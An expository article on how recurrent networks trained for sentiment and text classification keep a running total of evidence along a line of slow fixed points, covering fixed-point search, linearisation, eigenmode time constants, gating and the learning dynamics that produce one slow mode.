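# Line and simplex attractors in recurrent networks trained to classify text

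## Recurrent networks, sentiment labels and the tools for analysing a trained network

Sentiment classification means labelling a text by the attitude its writer expresses, usually as positive or negative. A recurrent neural network processes the text one word at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each word to the next. In 2019 and 2020 a group of researchers, most of them at Google, analysed trained networks of this kind and found that they keep a running total of the evidence as a position along a line of nearly motionless hidden states. With more than two labels, the line becomes a triangle, a tetrahedron or another simple shape. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most language work.

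### The task and the networks

The network takes in a review word by word and produces a single label after the last word. Write $x_t$ for the vector that encodes the word at position $t$, and $h_t$ for the hidden state after that word. Every recurrent network then has the form

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

with the same function $F$ at every step. Whatever the network retains about the first word has to survive every later application of $F$ inside the vector $h$. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, used hidden states of 256 numbers (512 for one architecture) and fed in each word as a learned vector of 128 numbers.

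After the last word, at position $T$, a linear layer turns the final hidden state $h_T$ into scores, or logits. With two labels, one score is enough. It is $w^\top h_T + b$, a weighted sum of the entries of $h_T$ plus a constant, and a score above zero means "positive". With $N$ labels there are $N$ scores, $y = W h_T + b$, and each row of $W$ is the readout vector for one class. Changing $h_T$ in a direction perpendicular to all the readout vectors doesn't change the scores, so only the part of $h_T$ that lies along those vectors affects the label.

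Training adjusts the weights to make the final labels correct. It does not specify what the hidden state should look like halfway through a review, or require it to hold a running total, so researchers have to discover the mechanism after training.

Architectures differ in their choice of $F$. A plain ("vanilla") recurrent network recomputes the whole state at each step from weighted sums of the old state and the new word. Gated networks can also copy. The simplest of them, the update-gate network (UGRNN), has the rule

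$$h_t = g \cdot h_{t-1} + (1-g) \cdot c$$

where the dot means entry-by-entry multiplication. The candidate $c$ is a proposed new state, $\tanh(W^{ch}h_{t-1} + W^{cx}x_t + b^c)$. The gate $g$ comes from a sum of the same form with its own weights, squashed to lie between 0 and 1. Where an entry of $g$ is close to 1 the old value stays, and where it is close to 0 the candidate overwrites it.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) adds a second gate, which scales the old state before it enters the candidate and can exclude parts of it. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a second vector, the cell, alongside the hidden state. Separate gates control how much old cell content to keep and how much new content to add, and the two need not sum to one. A third gate controls how much of the cell appears in the hidden state. Aitken and colleagues counted both vectors as the state in their analysis,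 which gives it 512 dimensions.

### Word counting and the data

The natural baseline for all of these is the bag-of-words model, which assigns a fixed weight to each word, adds up the weights of the words in a review and classifies the review by the sign of the total. It ignores word order, so "not bad, good" and "not good, bad" get the same score. On Yelp reviews it comes within a few percentage points of the best gated networks, which suggests that the task is mostly a matter of counting positive and negative words.

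Researchers can also use a bag-of-words model to list positive and negative words for testing how a recurrent network responds to them. They choose the words with the largest positive and negative weights. Because the bag-of-words model is fitted separately, the list doesn't depend on the network under study.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained vanilla, update-gate, GRU and LSTM networks on three datasets with two labels:

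- Yelp: about 500,000 user reviews of businesses.
- IMDB: 50,000 strongly positive or strongly negative film reviews.
- Stanford Sentiment Treebank: 11,855 sentences from film reviews.

Aitken and colleagues went back to Yelp with its original one-to-five-star labels and added four more datasets:

- Amazon: product reviews with one to five stars, 86 words long on average.
- AG News: news descriptions in four categories (world, sports, business, science and technology), 35 words on average.
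- DBPedia: Wikipedia abstracts in 14 categories such as "athlete" and "village", 56 words on average.
- GoEmotions: 58,000 Reddit comments tagged with any number of 27 emotions, 16 words on average.

Text length determines how long a network has to retain evidence. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report an average of about 175 words for Yelp reviews, while Aitken and colleagues report 143.

### Why single units are a poor guide

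An obvious way to study a trained network is to look for units (single entries of the hidden state) whose activity a person can interpret. A well-known example is *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. They then fitted a simple classifier to the network's final state, with a penalty that favours using few units, and one unit stood out. A threshold on that unit alone labelled IMDB reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096. When they held the unit at +1 or −1 during text generation, the network produced mostly positive or mostly negative reviews, respectively.

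So the "sentiment neuron" carries sentiment and influences the output, but the network may also store sentiment elsewhere. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that removing the unit from the classifier barely reduced accuracy and sometimes increased it. A classifier with 100 randomly chosen units did better than one with the sentiment neuron.

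Geometry helps explain these results. Suppose a network with 256 units stores sentiment as a position $s$ along a unit-length direction in its state space, and the direction's components are all equal in size. Each component is then 1/16 in size, since 256 × (1/16)² = 1. Every unit's activity includes $\pm s/16$, mixed with whatever else the unit responds to, so no single unit looks like a sentiment detector even though the whole state records sentiment exactly. Deleting one unit removes 1/256 of the direction's squared length. If one unit has a much larger component than the others, it looks like a sentiment neuron, but a hundred others together can still record sentiment.

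Studies of other networks broadly support this, with some complications. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues deleted units and measured the damage in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They found that a unit's class selectivity (how strongly it prefers one class) is a poor predictor of how much the network needs it. Leavitt and Morcos noted in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that deletion studies conflict. When researchers deleted many units cumulatively, selectivity looked mildly useful, perhaps because redundant units mask the loss of any single one. Deletion also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units in the first place, so Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training. They reported in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that networks don't need it and that it sometimes makes them worse. Much of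 this work concerns image classifiers, though that last paper cites similar findings for language.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues cited Morcos and colleagues' result as a reason to analyse the whole hidden state. They also plotted every unit of a sentiment LSTM over the first 150 words of a review, and the traces were too tangled to read. Later work on large language models also favours directions over units. According to *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, a single direction in activation space captures most of the sentiment information across a range of models.

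### Fixed points and how to find them

The alternative is to treat the network as a dynamical system, a state that changes under a fixed rule, and to look for fixed points, where the state stops changing. A precedent from neuroscience is H. S. Seung's *How the brain keeps the eyes still* (1996), on how the brain holds the eyes at a given horizontal position after a movement ends. Seung reinterpreted existing recordings as evidence that the persistent patterns of neural activity form an attractive line of fixed points, which would let the circuit hold any position in a continuous range. Such a line requires positive feedback tuned to exactly cancel the natural decay of neural activity.

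For a recurrent network, a fixed point is a hidden state $h^*$ that the update leaves unchanged when the input is zero: $h^* = F(h^*, 0)$. The network normally gets a new word at every step, and setting the input to zero isolates what it does by itself between informative words. The average word vector in the 2019 study was also almost exactly zero, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues got the same results when they repeated the analysis with that average in place of zero.

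A fixed point is stable if nearby states move towards it and unstable if they move away. Many are saddles, which attract along most directions and repel along a few. Running a network until it settles will find the stable points but miss the saddles. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed a search that finds both kinds. In the form that the 2019 study used, it minimises

$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\,\|h - F(h, 0)\|^2$$

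where $N$ here is the number of units. This is the average squared change per unit in one step, and it equals zero only at a fixed point. The search uses the same gradient methods as training, except that the weights stay frozen and the hidden state itself is the thing to adjust.

Because $q$ has many separate minima, the search has to start from many points. These are usually states that the network visits while processing test reviews, which keeps the search in the region that matters for the task. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, started from 10,000 such states. Aitken and colleagues added random noise to their starting states to sample nearby states as well.

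In practice, researchers accept points where $q$ is close to zero, which are called approximate fixed points or slow points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues accepted any point with $q$ below $10^{-8}$, found about 500 of them for each architecture, and saw similar results with other thresholds. Below that threshold, the typical (root-mean-square) change in a unit is less than 0.0001 per word, while the units of a GRU range between −1 and 1. Even if every step moved in the same direction at that speed, 175 words would shift a typical unit by less than 0.02, which is negligible for labelling a review.

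Sussillo and Barak had tried the method on artificial tasks. In one, a network of 1,000 units had to remember the sign of the last pulse on each of three input lines, which makes eight possible memories. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory, and most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction. When they varied the strength of an input pulse in small steps, the state passed closer and closer to a saddle before it moved to the next memory.

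Another of their tasks is closer to the sentiment case. A network of 100 units had to output the average of the last two input pulses, which could take any value, so it had to hold two continuous quantities. It formed a two-dimensional sheet of slow points containing only two true fixed points. The state did drift across the sheet, but Sussillo and Barak ran the network for 1,000 seconds to trace the drift, and a normal trial lasted about 30. A search for exact fixed points would have missed nearly all of this structure. They described their tasks as intentionally simple and left open whether the method would help with harder ones. Sentiment classification, with real text and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, was a fair test of that. (Researchers now apply the same vocabulary to transformers, too: Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, draws on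 about 200 papers.)

### Linearisation

A list of slow points doesn't reveal how the state moves around them. For that the researchers replace $F$, near each point, with its best linear approximation. Write $\Delta h$ for the displacement of the hidden state from a fixed point $h^*$. Then

$$\Delta h_t \approx J^{rec}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J^{inp}\,x_t$$

Here $J^{rec}$ is the recurrent Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in unit $i$ at the next step per small change in unit $j$ now. The entries of the input Jacobian $J^{inp}$ are the changes in each unit per small change in each component of the input. Each fixed point has its own pair of matrices.

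Sussillo and Barak worked out that the linear approximation is valid where the linear term is larger than both the drift at the point and the curvature terms that the approximation drops. At a true fixed point the drift is zero, so this condition always holds in some neighbourhood. At a slow point it can hold in a shell around the point, because the drift dominates closer in and the curvature terms dominate farther out.

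The gain is that the effects of separate words now simply add up. A word that comes $k$ steps before the end contributes $(J^{rec})^k J^{inp} x$ to the final state, whatever the other words are. To see what repeated multiplication by $J^{rec}$ does, split it into eigenmodes, patterns of activity that the matrix only rescales. Each mode has an eigenvalue $\lambda_a$, the factor by which the pattern changes per step, and the contribution becomes

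$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k \; r_a \, \ell_a^\top J^{inp} x$$

The expression is easiest to read from right to left. $J^{inp}x$ is the immediate change that the word makes to the hidden state. The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ measures how much of that change goes into mode $a$, the factor $\lambda_a^k$ scales that amount after $k$ more words, and the right eigenvector $r_a$ gives the direction of the result in state space. The left and right eigenvectors of a mode generally differ, so a network can pick up evidence along one direction and store it along another.

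In the 2019 study, linearising around the nearest fixed point at each step predicted the next state with an error of around 10% for a single step. Over a whole review, these errors accumulate, and the linear version classifies much worse than the real network. Linearisation therefore explains what happens locally to a word's contribution, but it can't replace the network.

### Time constants

If the magnitude of an eigenvalue is below 1 its mode decays, if it is above 1 the mode grows, and at exactly 1 the mode holds its value indefinitely. (Eigenvalues can be complex numbers, in which case the mode also oscillates, but the magnitude alone sets how long it lasts.) Since magnitudes such as 0.99 and 0.999 are hard to compare by eye, it helps to convert them into a number of words. Setting $|\lambda|^t = e^{-t/\tau}$ for a decaying mode and solving for $\tau$ gives the time constant

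$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\ln|\lambda||}$$

which is the number of words over which the mode falls to about 37% of its size. The share left after $t$ words is $e^{-t/\tau}$:

| Eigenvalue magnitude | Time constant (words) | Left after 10 words | Left after 175 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99% | 84% |
| 0.990 | 100 | 90% | 17% |
| 0.905 | 10 | 37% | practically nothing |
| 0.607 | 2 | 0.7% | practically nothing |

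Over an average Yelp review of 175 words, a mode with a time constant of 1,000 keeps about 84% of what the first word put into it, and one with a time constant of 100 keeps about 17%. (With the shorter average of 143 words, the figures are 87% and 24%.) Only the first mode could support a total that weighs early and late words roughly evenly, yet the two eigenvalues differ by less than 0.01. Seung's line of fixed points required this same fine tuning.

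A toy version of the update-gate network can reach a long time constant in two ways. A single unit with a constant gate $g$ and a candidate that is roughly $w$ times the old state has an eigenvalue of $g + (1-g)w$. With $w = 0$ there is no feedback, and the gate must be 0.999 to give a time constant of 1,000. With $w = 1$ the feedback replaces exactly what the gate removes, so the eigenvalue is 1 for any $g$. A real network has hundreds of interacting units and gates that change with every word, so the researchers compute the eigenvalues from the full Jacobian instead of reading them off the gates.

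### Principal components

The remaining tool, principal component analysis, helps with plotting hidden states, which have 256 dimensions. It takes the hidden states from many test reviews and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. If the first two directions account for nearly all of the variance, a two-dimensional plot along them shows nearly everything about how the states are arranged. The same plot can include fixed points and readout vectors.

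The variances along the components also give an estimate of how many dimensions a network uses. One measure is the number of components needed to reach 95% of the total variance. Another is the participation ratio, the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares. Three equal variances, with the rest zero, give a ratio of exactly 3, while variances of 98, 1 and 1 give about 1.04. Aitken and colleagues compared several measures on artificial data and found that these two came closest to the theoretically expected dimensions.

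A direction in which the state seldom moves, or moves only briefly, adds little to the variance but can still change the label. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that words such as "not" and "extremely" push the state in directions that the top two components miss. They identified those directions only by tracking how the input Jacobian changes after each word.

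## The line of near-fixed points in sentiment networks

To add up sentiment, a network's state has to move with each informative word and then stay in place until the next one. A line attractor, the one-dimensional case of a continuous attractor, allows both. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) defines a continuous attractor as a set of fixed points that are stable in the directions leading off the set and marginally stable along it, so a push along it neither grows nor dies away. In a network that updates once per word, the recurrent Jacobian at every point of an exact line attractor has one eigenvalue equal to 1, for the direction of the line, and all the others are below 1 in magnitude.

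Their simplest example has two units that suppress each other. While both are active, they follow

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 - x_2 + 1, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2 - x_1 + 1$$

where the dot means rate of change. Adding the equations shows that the sum $x_1 + x_2$ settles quickly at 1. Subtracting them shows that the difference $x_1 - x_2$ doesn't change at all. The state therefore falls onto the segment where the sum is 1 and stays wherever it lands. An input that raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$ moves it along the segment for good, so the difference works as a running total. (Time is continuous here, so a mode that holds its value has an eigenvalue of 0 instead of 1.)

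### Mechanisms that resemble a line attractor

Small changes to this example produce two rival mechanisms. If each unit suppresses the other with strength 0.99 instead of 1, the difference shrinks by 1% per unit of time, and the state slides back to the middle of the segment. This is a leaky integrator, which still adds up its inputs but has a single resting point and a total that decays, here with a time constant of 100. A sentiment network like this would give the end of a review more weight than the beginning.

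With a strength of 1.01, the difference grows by 1% per unit of time until one unit silences the other. The system then has two stable states with a saddle between them. A sentiment network could use two discrete attractors like these, one for each label. Its final state would reflect which label had more evidence but not how much more, so ten compliments and twenty could leave it in the same state. This is a serious candidate for how the network works, since the task only requires a binary label. It is also easy to build. *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems* (Jordan, Sokół and Park, 2019) shows that even a GRU with one unit can have two stable points separated by an unstable one.

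The remaining rival is a region that is merely slow. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, define a ghost as a point where the speed of the state reaches a local minimum above zero, while the state is stable in all other directions. Close to a ghost, the position $\kappa$ along the slow direction follows

$$\dot\kappa = r + \kappa^2$$

with a small positive $r$. The right-hand side is never zero, so nothing stops the state. Starting from the slowest point, it escapes after about $\pi/(2\sqrt r)$ units of time, or 157 when $r$ is 0.0001. For much of a Yelp review, such a state would look almost motionless. But a ghost provides a delay, and Dinc and colleagues treat it as a delayed switch. Every state that passes through leaves in the same direction, so a ghost can't hold positive and negative totals apart.

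### Four predictions

Maheswaranathan and colleagues plotted the hidden states of their networks during test reviews. The state started near the centre and moved step by step towards one end for positive reviews and towards the other for negative ones. They proposed that the networks approximate a line attractor and derived four predictions:

1. The fixed points form a roughly one-dimensional set that lines up with the readout vector.
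2. Every fixed point attracts nearby states and is marginally stable. Without informative input, the state should quickly approach the closest fixed point and then hardly move.
3. Around each fixed point, positive and negative words push the state in ways that a linear boundary can separate.
4. The network integrates these pushes along the direction of the line.

A pair of discrete attractors should instead appear as a few isolated points, and in a leaky integrator every state should drift back to the same place. How clearly an experiment can tell them apart depends on the speed of that drift.

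### Evidence from the LSTM trained on Yelp

The 2019 study uses an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews as its working example. Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran it on 1,000 test reviews, pooled all the hidden states and applied principal component analysis. The top two or three components explained about 90% of the variance. In an untrained LSTM run on the same reviews, the variance was spread over many more dimensions, so the low dimensionality comes from training and not from the text or the architecture. Low dimensionality doesn't identify the mechanism, though, because a leaky integrator or a pair of discrete attractors would also move the state mostly along one direction.

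In a more specific test, the researchers started the network from states it had visited during test reviews and ran it with the input set to zero. In every case, the change per step, relative to the size of the state, approached zero within a few steps, and often was small from the start. So the network is usually close to a fixed point while it processes a review, and it returns quickly when a word moves it away.

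The roughly 500 approximate fixed points lay along a curve. The principal components computed from the hidden states alone also captured nearly all the variance among the fixed points, so the fixed points occupy the same narrow region as the states the network visits. The main direction of the curve lined up with the readout vector. Without that alignment, position along the curve could record sentiment without affecting the score.

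A flat projection can make a scattered cloud look like a curve, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues also used locally linear embedding. This method describes each point as a weighted combination of its nearest neighbours in the full state space, then computes coordinates that preserve those weights as closely as possible. They used it to assign each fixed point a single coordinate between −1 and 1. The method returns coordinates for any set of points, so these values alone prove little. But the order of the points by this coordinate matched their order along the curve in the projection, which supports the hypothesis that they lie along a curve in the full space.

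At each fixed point, nearly all the eigenmodes were stable, and only a few had eigenvalues close to 1 in magnitude. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, the next two had time constants of about 100, and the rest decayed faster. Only the slowest mode can therefore retain information from the opening of an average review nearly intact until the end. Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledged that several modes probably contribute to the network's performance, but limited their analysis to the slowest.

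The 500 points are good evidence against a fast leak, or against two attractors with a strong pull, but they can't rule out a very slow version of either. A leaky integrator with an eigenvalue of 0.999 moves back towards its resting point by 0.1% of its displacement per word. If the displacement is 0.1 per unit, the change is 0.0001 per unit, which is exactly the threshold for an approximate fixed point. Such an integrator would therefore also yield a long line of accepted points. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, only states within 0.01 per unit of the resting point would meet the threshold, and the line would be a tenth as long.

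### What gates contribute

A gated network can use its gates to hold a value. When the LSTM's gate on old content (the forget gate) is near 1 and its gate on new content is near 0, the cell keeps nearly all of its old value and the current word has little effect. In a GRU or an update-gate network, a single gate sets both amounts, so keeping more of the old value means letting in less of the candidate (the proposed new value). A gate of 0.999 keeps 99.9% of the old value but lets in only 0.1% of the candidate. Since the old value and the candidate both lie between −1 and 1, a word can then change a unit by at most 0.002. But the gate depends on the current word, so it can stay near 1 for neutral words and drop for informative ones.

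However, copying slows the state without creating new fixed points. At a fixed point of the update-gate network, $h = g \cdot h + (1-g) \cdot c$, which reduces to $h = c$ for any gate below 1. Jordan and colleagues made the same point about the continuous-time GRU, where the update gate changes the speed of the motion but not the layout of the fixed points. For a line of fixed points, the recurrent weights have to make the candidate equal the old state at every position along the line. In GRUs with two units, Jordan and colleagues found as many as 11 isolated fixed points but never a continuum. The closest was a short stretch where the state moves arbitrarily slowly, which they called a "pseudo-line attractor".

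Copying also preserves information that is irrelevant to sentiment. If all the gates in a network are near 1, nearly all its modes are slow, so it retains the side effects of neutral words for as long as it retains sentiment. In *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020) calculated what happens in large, untrained networks with random weights. As the update gates of a GRU become more switch-like, each close to either 0 or 1, eigenvalues accumulate at 1. In the limit, the share of eigenvalues at exactly 1 equals the share of gates set to copy, which is half when the gates have no bias. A GRU with 256 units would then have 128 modes that never decay. The forget gate of an LSTM has a similar effect. The trained Yelp LSTM, by contrast, had one mode that decayed over about 1,000 words and two that decayed over about 100.

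These calculations help explain why gated networks acquire slow modes easily. An exact line attractor requires finely tuned weights, as Seung's model of eye position did. Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2020), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, studied a related continuous-time model in which the parameter $g_h$ sets the gain of the units. Without switch-like gates, the resting state becomes unstable once $g_h$ passes 2, and chaotic activity follows. With perfectly switch-like gates, the network is marginally stable for any $g_h$ from 2 to about 6.2, so no fine tuning is necessary. In one simulation, they applied an input for 10 times a single unit's time constant. The input's trace lasted long after the input ended if it pointed along a slow mode, but faded quickly if it wasn't aligned with the slow modes.

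But the result is a slow region with many dimensions, not a line, so something else must select the one direction that carries sentiment. Gates can't be essential either, since Maheswaranathan and colleagues found approximate line attractors in vanilla recurrent networks, which have no gates.

### How training produces one slow mode

The clearest account of that selection comes from a much simpler system. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, derived how training shapes a network that has no gates and no nonlinearity. Leaving out scale factors, its hidden state follows

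$$\dot h = -h + W h + u\,x(t)$$

and its output is $v^\top h$. The vector $u$ feeds in the signal $x(t)$, which is random noise, and $v$ reads out the answer. The target output is a leaky running total of the noise, in which each input fades as $e^{-c_* t}$. A mode of $W$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ has a time constant of $1/(1-\lambda)$, so the network needs an eigenvalue of $1 - c_*$.

In the main example, a network of 250 units starts with small random weights. The eigenvalues of $W$ fill a disc of radius 0.2 around zero, which limits the network's memory to about 1.25 units of time. The target has $c_* = 0.2$, a time constant of 5. At first, training changes $u$ in proportion to $v$ and $v$ in proportion to $u$. Their common component therefore grows exponentially while their difference shrinks, and both vectors turn towards the average of their starting directions. Training also adds multiples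 of $v u^\top$ to $W$, which strengthens feedback along a single direction. Once this feedback is strong enough, one eigenvalue leaves the disc.

From then on, all the gradients point along that direction, and two numbers describe the rest of learning. One is the decay rate $c$ of the new mode. The other is the common scale $u$ of the read-in and readout. Over training time $s$, they follow

$$\frac{dc}{ds} = u^2\left(\frac{u^2}{2c^2} - \frac{2}{(c+c_*)^2}\right), \qquad \frac{du}{ds} = -u\left(\frac{u^2}{c} - \frac{2}{c+c_*}\right)$$

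Both rates are zero at $u = 1$ and $c = c_*$, where the network matches the target exactly. The other 249 eigenvalues stay roughly where they began, because training amplifies only the direction that connects the input to the output. A network can therefore end up with one slow mode among hundreds of fast ones. Bordelon and colleagues call the result a "detuned line attractor" because the slow mode's eigenvalue stops short of 1.

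The terms with $c$ in the denominator also make learning abrupt, with a long plateau and then a sudden drop in error. Dinc and colleagues found a related effect in low-rank nonlinear networks trained on working-memory tasks, where ghosts formed before the sudden improvements. A slow region can therefore be a stage in learning as well as an alternative to the final mechanism.

Training doesn't always produce a single slow mode. When the initial weights are large enough for the disc to include the target eigenvalue, training combines existing modes, and the eigenvalues hardly move. In one such run, the disc had a radius of 0.98 and the target eigenvalue was 0.7. Bordelon and colleagues also constructed chains, in which each unit feeds the next, that approximate the target as closely as desired without a slow mode. However, the slowest mode of the Yelp LSTM lasts about 1,000 words, which corresponds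 to a target eigenvalue of about 0.999 if one word is one unit of time. The disc would need a radius above 0.999 to include it, so under the theory, training is more likely to create a new, separate mode.

This may not carry over to the sentiment LSTM. The theory assumes a linear network, inputs with no correlation over time and a correct answer at every moment, whereas the LSTM is nonlinear, processes sentences whose words are correlated, and is trained with only one label per review. The Yelp LSTM also had modes at two different timescales. When Bordelon and colleagues gave their network a target with three timescales, several eigenvalues left the disc, collided and separated again, and the theory could not describe their paths.

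### What "approximate" means

An anonymous reviewer of the conference paper by Maheswaranathan and colleagues objected that the line isn't uniform. The time constants and the error of the linear approximation differ from point to point, and the reviewer expected the speed of drift to differ too. The reviewer was satisfied with the reply and raised the score, but the published paper leaves open whether evidence accumulates faster where the drift is larger. It does plot the time constants against position, and the time constant of the slowest mode ranges from hundreds to thousands of words along the line.

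That range matters for a 175-word review. If the slowest mode has a time constant of 300 words, the first word keeps about 56% of its effect by the end of the review, and if the time constant is 3,000 words, it keeps about 94%. An early word's influence would then depend on where on the line the state sits afterwards. The formula for the time constants takes an absolute value, so eigenvalues of 0.999 and 1.001 both give about 1,000 words, although nearby states move slowly towards the point in the first case and away from it in the second. If the two kinds of point alternate along the line, it is a series of weak attractors with saddles between them.

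Ságodi and colleagues offer a way to make sense of such imperfect lines. Almost any change to a network's parameters destroys an exact continuous attractor, but a theorem about dynamical systems guarantees that a small enough change leaves something behind. If the original attractor is bounded and attracts strongly from the sides, a set of states with the same shape survives close to it. That set still attracts nearby states, and the motion along it is slow. They call this an approximate continuous attractor, whatever the exact arrangement of fixed points on it. They also bound the damage to memory. Averaged over starting positions, the state moves no farther in time $t$ than

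$$t \times (\text{fastest drift anywhere on the set})$$

By this standard, variation along the line is harmless as long as the fastest drift, multiplied by the length of a review, is small compared with the distances that affect the label. Each approximate fixed point in the Yelp LSTM meets this condition, since the threshold on $q$ keeps its drift negligible over an average review. But the bound depends on the fastest drift anywhere on the line, and these points were selected for being slow, so they can't be used to determine the drift in the gaps between them. The most important measurement is therefore the speed along the whole line, which the reviewer requested.

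Experiments with other tasks suggest that strings of weak attractors are common. Ságodi and colleagues trained vanilla, GRU and LSTM networks to remember an angle or to update one from a velocity signal, tasks that call for a ring instead of a line. Most often they found a slow ring on which stable points and saddles alternate. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) found the same alternation in GRUs and LSTMs trained to integrate velocity. They judged the networks more harshly, concluding that they break a continuous variable into discrete states. The networks' eigenvalues also formed a diffuse cloud, without the clear gap between slow and fast modes that Ságodi and colleagues reported for their example networks.

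The better reading depends on how long and how precisely the network has to remember. Any drift adds error in an angle task, but a binary sentiment label changes only if the drift carries the state across the boundary between positive and negative. For a Yelp review, a string of weak attractors and an exact line would usually give the same answer. The difference would show up on much longer texts. Ságodi and colleagues found that networks with similar errors over the 256 steps they had trained on could have very different errors after that, depending on how many fixed points they had. In the Yelp LSTM, a mode with a time constant of 1,000 words would keep only about 14% of the first word's effect by the end of a 2,000-word review.

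## How each word moves the state along the line

A line of slow points lets a network hold a total between words. To keep the total right, each word must move the state along the line by an amount that matches its sentiment. The linear approximation gives a formula for this movement with three factors, each of which Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured in their trained networks.

### The contribution of one word

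Suppose the state starts at a fixed point, so that $\Delta h_0 = 0$. The first word moves it to $\Delta h_1 = J^{inp}x_1$. At the second step, the recurrent Jacobian acts on that displacement and the second word adds its own push:

$$\Delta h_2 = J^{rec}J^{inp}x_1 + J^{inp}x_2$$

Each further word multiplies everything accumulated so far by $J^{rec}$ and adds one new term. After $T$ words the displacement is

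$$\Delta h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (J^{rec})^{T-t} J^{inp} x_t$$

No term contains more than one word, so each word has a contribution of its own.

To evaluate the matrix power, write $J^{rec} = R\Lambda L$. The columns of $R$ are the right eigenvectors $r_a$, the diagonal of $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues $\lambda_a$, and the rows of $L = R^{-1}$ are the left eigenvectors $\ell_a^\top$. Squaring the matrix gives $R\Lambda L R\Lambda L$, and since $LR$ is the identity, this is just $R\Lambda^2 L$. The same cancellation works for any power. For a word with $k$ more words after it, the result is the sum over modes given earlier:

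$$R\Lambda^k L J^{inp}x = \sum_a \lambda_a^k \; r_a \,(\ell_a^\top J^{inp} x)$$

The bracket is a single number for each mode. For the slowest mode, Maheswaranathan and colleagues call it the input projection. If $\lambda_1$ is close to 1 and the other modes have decayed, the lasting effect of the word is approximately

$$r_1\,(\ell_1^\top J^{inp}x)$$

So $\ell_1$ determines what the network retains. Two words can push the state in quite different directions and still have the same lasting effect if their input projections are equal.

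In trained networks, $J^{rec}$ generally isn't symmetric, so $\ell_1$ and $r_1$ can point in different directions, and a push that starts mostly off the line can end up on it. If $J^{rec}$ were symmetric, $\ell_1$ and $r_1$ would point the same way, and the network would retain only the part of a push that already lay along the line.

### A two-unit example

Take a network with two units and the recurrent Jacobian

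$$J^{rec} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

At each step, the first unit keeps its value and gains 0.4 times the value of the second, while the second unit loses half its value. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5, and the slow mode has the right eigenvector $(1, 0)$, so the line attractor runs along the first unit's axis. Its left eigenvector is $(1, 0.8)$. The second entry is 0.8 because an activity of 1 in the second unit adds 0.4 to the first at the next step, then 0.2, then 0.1 and so on, for a total of 0.8.

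Now let a word push the state by $(0.1, 0.5)$. Its input projection is $1 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and with no further input the state moves as follows:

| Steps after the word | Position along the line | Distance off the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Many | 0.5 | 0 |

The word moves the state 0.1 along the line at first and 0.5 in the end. A second word pushes the state by $(0.4, -0.5)$. Its immediate effect on the first unit is four times as large as the first word's, but its shift along the line falls from 0.4 to 0.2, then 0.1, and finally to zero, because its input projection is $0.4 - 0.4 = 0$.

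A network can therefore ignore an input in two ways: the push can be small or perpendicular to $\ell_1$. Networks trained to add up one of two inputs, depending on context, use the second method. According to *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, their leading left eigenvector turns with the context so that it is perpendicular to the irrelevant input, while their leading right eigenvector keeps its direction.

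Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023) showed in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks* that how a word's effect divides between push and selection depends partly on the choice of variables. The state of a vanilla network can be described by its units' outputs or by their total inputs before the squashing function. Let $W$ be the recurrent weights, $u$ the input from a word, and $D$ a diagonal matrix of the units' gains (the slopes of the squashing function at the fixed point). For outputs, the recurrent Jacobian is $DW$ and the word's push is $Du$. For total inputs, they are $WD$ and $u$, so the push doesn't depend on the state. The two Jacobians have the same eigenvalues, but the left eigenvector changes from $\ell$ to $D\ell$. If the eigenvectors are scaled consistently, the input projection is $\ell^\top D u$ in both descriptions. The projection is therefore a sounder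 quantity to interpret than the angle between a push and an eigenvector.

### Positive, negative and neutral words

Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed the immediate push $J^{inp}x$ of positive, negative and neutral words, sorted by bag-of-words weight, in the Yelp LSTM. In the plane of the top two principal components, positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions, while neutral words had much smaller effects. The network thus ignores neutral words at least partly because they barely push the state, and not only because a left eigenvector filters them out.

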